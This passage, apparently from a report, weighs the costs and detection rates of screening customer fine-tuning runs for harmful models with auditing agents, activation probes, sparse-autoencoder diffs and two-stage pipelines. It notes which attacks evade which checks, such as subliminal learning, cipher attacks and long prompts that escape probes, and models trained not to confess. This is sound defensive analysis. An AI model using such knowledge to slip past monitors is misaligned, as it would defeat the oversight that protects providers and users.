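A score averaged over all thresholds can be misleading. Egler and colleagues report the same average, 0.811, for the agent's two largest sets of tools, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the agent caught 4.2% of the harmful models with one set and 56.2% with the other.

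Choosing the threshold also means putting a value on a missed attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that read Gemini's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When setting thresholds, Google DeepMind counted one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic as much as ten points of missed attacks. For the example provider, one point of false alarms costs $99,900 a year in reviews, and ten points of misses is ten harmful runs. With the same weighting, each missed run would therefore be valued at about $10,000.

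At that value, the agent with a cheap file summary would be worth buying, but the agent with the fullest tools would not. Raising that agent's allowed false-positive rate from 1% to 5% would be much worse, because it would catch four more harmful runs a year but add about 4,000 reviews, at roughly $100,000 per extra run caught. However, Google DeepMind chose its weights for single requests, and a harmful model can answer thousands of them.

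### Whether behavioural screens dominate

One screen dominates another if it costs no more and detects at least as many harmful runs at every false-positive rate the provider might choose. A provider would have no reason to use the dominated screen unless it catches harmful runs the other misses and is worth adding as a second check.

Even with its fullest tools, the agent costs about a ninth as much as Delta-Crosscoder. Once the provider counts staff, the agent's basic version also costs less than a new shared dictionary at 100,000 runs. The agent can't match the cost of a dictionary that is already in use, because no audit costs as little as 2 cents.

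*AuditBench* provides the best evidence on how well behavioural screens detect hidden behaviour. Its agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best behavioural tool, which used a helper model to write many pieces of text for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one kind of model, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most effectively not to confess. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any kind of model.

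*AuditBench* doesn't test model diffing, though. Its sparse autoencoder tool lists the latents most active in the target model without comparing them to the model before tuning, so the list could include a latent for ordinary grammar that a diff would cancel out. *AuditBench* also reports success rates without false-positive rates, because every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour.

Kempf and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that plain reading matched their dictionary, but both methods used only the models' replies. They say neither method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself. A dictionary may have an advantage when comparing many models at once. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionary-based comparisons produced valid findings more often than language models did when comparing several models, and about equally often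 when comparing two. That might help a provider that wants to compare each customer's model with many others.

The main argument against dominance is that a latent's activation can rise before behaviour changes, as latent #10's did in GPT-4o with 5% bad data. Wang and colleagues propose using such latents as an early warning. But an agent that reads the training file might catch the same problem, since Egler and colleagues' agent found harmful examples making up only 1% of a file. The agent would have more trouble with reinforcement tuning, or with subtly wrong medical advice, which a small model could easily summarise as normal.

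A diff could also be worth adding if it catches runs the agent misses. The most promising case is subliminal learning, the attack the agent found hardest to detect, because a latent check doesn't depend on the training file. Latent #10 might have risen if the tuned model had picked up its teacher's misalignment, but nobody has published that measurement.

Kramár and colleagues cite a study by Youstra and others in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did. To catch such an attack with a latent check, the provider would probably have to use the customer's own examples as prompts.

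Suppose a latent check catches 30% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (both numbers are invented). If the check's misses are independent of the agent's, adding it to the agent with the fullest tools would catch 13 more harmful runs a year. The extra reviews and readings would cost about $102,000, or $7,800 for each extra run caught, excluding the fixed cost. If the check catches only runs that the agent already catches, the provider would spend nearly as much without catching any more harmful runs.

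The provider should probably keep the two checks separate and flag a run if either one raises an alarm, because giving an agent more evidence can distract it. In *AuditBench*, agents that received summaries from another auditing program identified one behaviour, deference to users, in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without the summaries. But they identified another, a concern for animal welfare, in only 37 attempts, down from 60.

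### Using a cheap check to choose which runs to audit

A provider can also use a cheap check to save money, by auditing only the runs that the check flags. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, gives the arithmetic for two such stages. If their errors are independent:

**combined detection rate = first detection rate × second detection rate**

**combined false-positive rate = first false-positive rate × second false-positive rate**

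In its example, 5% of cases are real. The first stage catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. A second stage then checks the flagged cases, catching 85% of the real ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the others. This raises the share of correct alarms to 57% but lowers the share of real cases caught from 90% to 76.5%.

The next table applies this to the example provider, with the fullest agent as the second stage. The rates for the cheap check are assumptions, because none have been published for a latent check or any other diff. The totals include reviews and 2 cents a run for the check, but not the cost of building a dictionary.

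| Harmful runs the check passes on | Harmless runs the check passes on | Audits per year | Harmful runs caught | Lost at the first stage | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (no check) | all (no check) | 100,000 | 56 | 0 | $636,000 to $1,666,000 |
| 95% | 30% | 30,065 | 53 | 3 | $197,000 to $506,000 |
| 80% | 10% | 10,070 | 45 | 11 | $70,000 to $174,000 |
| 50% | 2% | 2,048 | 28 | 28 | $18,000 to $39,000 |

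In the 80% case, the provider saves at least $566,000 a year and catches 11 fewer harmful runs, a saving of about $50,000 for each extra run missed. The check is worth using if the provider values catching a harmful run at less than that. The first year's saving still might not cover a new dictionary, which costs $574,000 or more with staff. The weight difference, at 4 cents a run, or ten trait directions, at 14 cents, could be a better first stage if either proves accurate enough.

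The estimate of 11 lost detections is based on the assumption that the check and the agent make errors independently. The check misses 20 harmful runs. If the agent would have missed them all too, the provider loses nothing and still catches 56. If the agent would have caught all 20, the total falls to 36. The more their misses overlap, the fewer detections the provider loses by using the cheap check as a first stage, but the less the check adds as an additional screen.

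The check and the agent can also raise the same false alarms. Both might flag a harmless model trained on protein data, for example. If the check flags every harmless run that the agent would wrongly flag, the provider still has 999 false alarms to review. *Agentic Security* recommends that the two stages rely on different kinds of evidence, because two prompts to the same language model tend to fail on the same cases. Activations and replies are different kinds of evidence, which is one reason to use a diff as the first stage.

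Two-stage screening has been tested on similar problems. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses rules to choose which of an AI agent's actions a language model should audit. This used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action and cut the false-positive rate from 11.8% to 5.9%, but the detection rate also fell, from 81.5% to 72.8%. The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the two-stage method missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the unsafe behavior, such as a software upgrade that wasn't on the keyword list.

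Google DeepMind's design for Gemini loses less at the first stage because its probe clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that this made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. A fine-tuning provider might want to audit the highest-scoring runs too, since the agent's report would make them easier to review.

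In the same study, a cheap, simple probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks in very long ones, which its training data did not include. A latent check that catches 80% of the provider's test models could likewise miss almost every attack of a new kind.

Auditing a random sample of the cleared runs wouldn't reveal this. In the 80% case, the check clears about 90,000 runs a year, and 20 of them are harmful. Auditing a 1% sample would cost $4,800 to $14,000 and find a harmful run about once in nine years. The provider would learn more by submitting harmful runs of its own and counting how many the check sends to the agent.

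### Delay, review and appeals

Most customers would hardly notice a two-stage screen. In the 80% case, nine out of ten customers would wait 25 seconds for the check, and the rest would wait several more minutes for an audit. Delta-Crosscoder would make every customer wait at least four hours.

Human review takes much longer, but it affects fewer people. If reviewers take a day to deal with each alarm, a 1% false-positive rate adds an average of 15 minutes per run, half the time OpenAI's existing model tests take. Only flagged runs are delayed, however. At a 1% false-positive rate, 999 harmless runs each wait a day, and at 5%, nearly 5,000 do.

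The $100 for each review is a guess, and the cost of screening depends heavily on it. It pays for 24 minutes of work, so one engineer could review the year's 1,055 alarms in about a fifth of their working time. If each alarm took a full day, the cost would rise to $21 a run, more than any of the agent's audits. No provider is known to have published how long its reviewers take. Fraud teams and content moderators also work through many false alarms, but their timings would be a poor guide because checking a payment or a post is much simpler than checking a model that might misbehave only in cipher.

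Reviews could cost less if the same customers keep setting off the alarm. Suppose the 100,000 runs come from 500 customers who each tune 200 times a year. A 1% false-positive rate might then mean that five customers set off the alarm every time, perhaps because they train on an unusual language. The provider could review each of them once and expect similar results from their later runs. But an attacker could submit harmless jobs until the provider stops checking, so a large change in the data or the readings should trigger a new review.

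If the provider waives the fee for blocked jobs, as Microsoft does, blocking a flagged model without a review would save only $25 on a typical job, because the provider would avoid a $100 review but lose $75. Reviewing a false alarm is cheaper than blocking it if the customer's use of the model would have brought in more than $25 of profit. Customers who appeal would need a review anyway, and some of the others might move to a different provider.

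Reviewers also make mistakes, and they would see about 18 false alarms for every harmful model flagged. If they wrongly cleared a fifth of the flagged harmful models, the number caught would fall from 56 to 45. If they also upheld 5% of the false alarms, 50 harmless models would stay blocked, slightly more than the 45 harmful ones.
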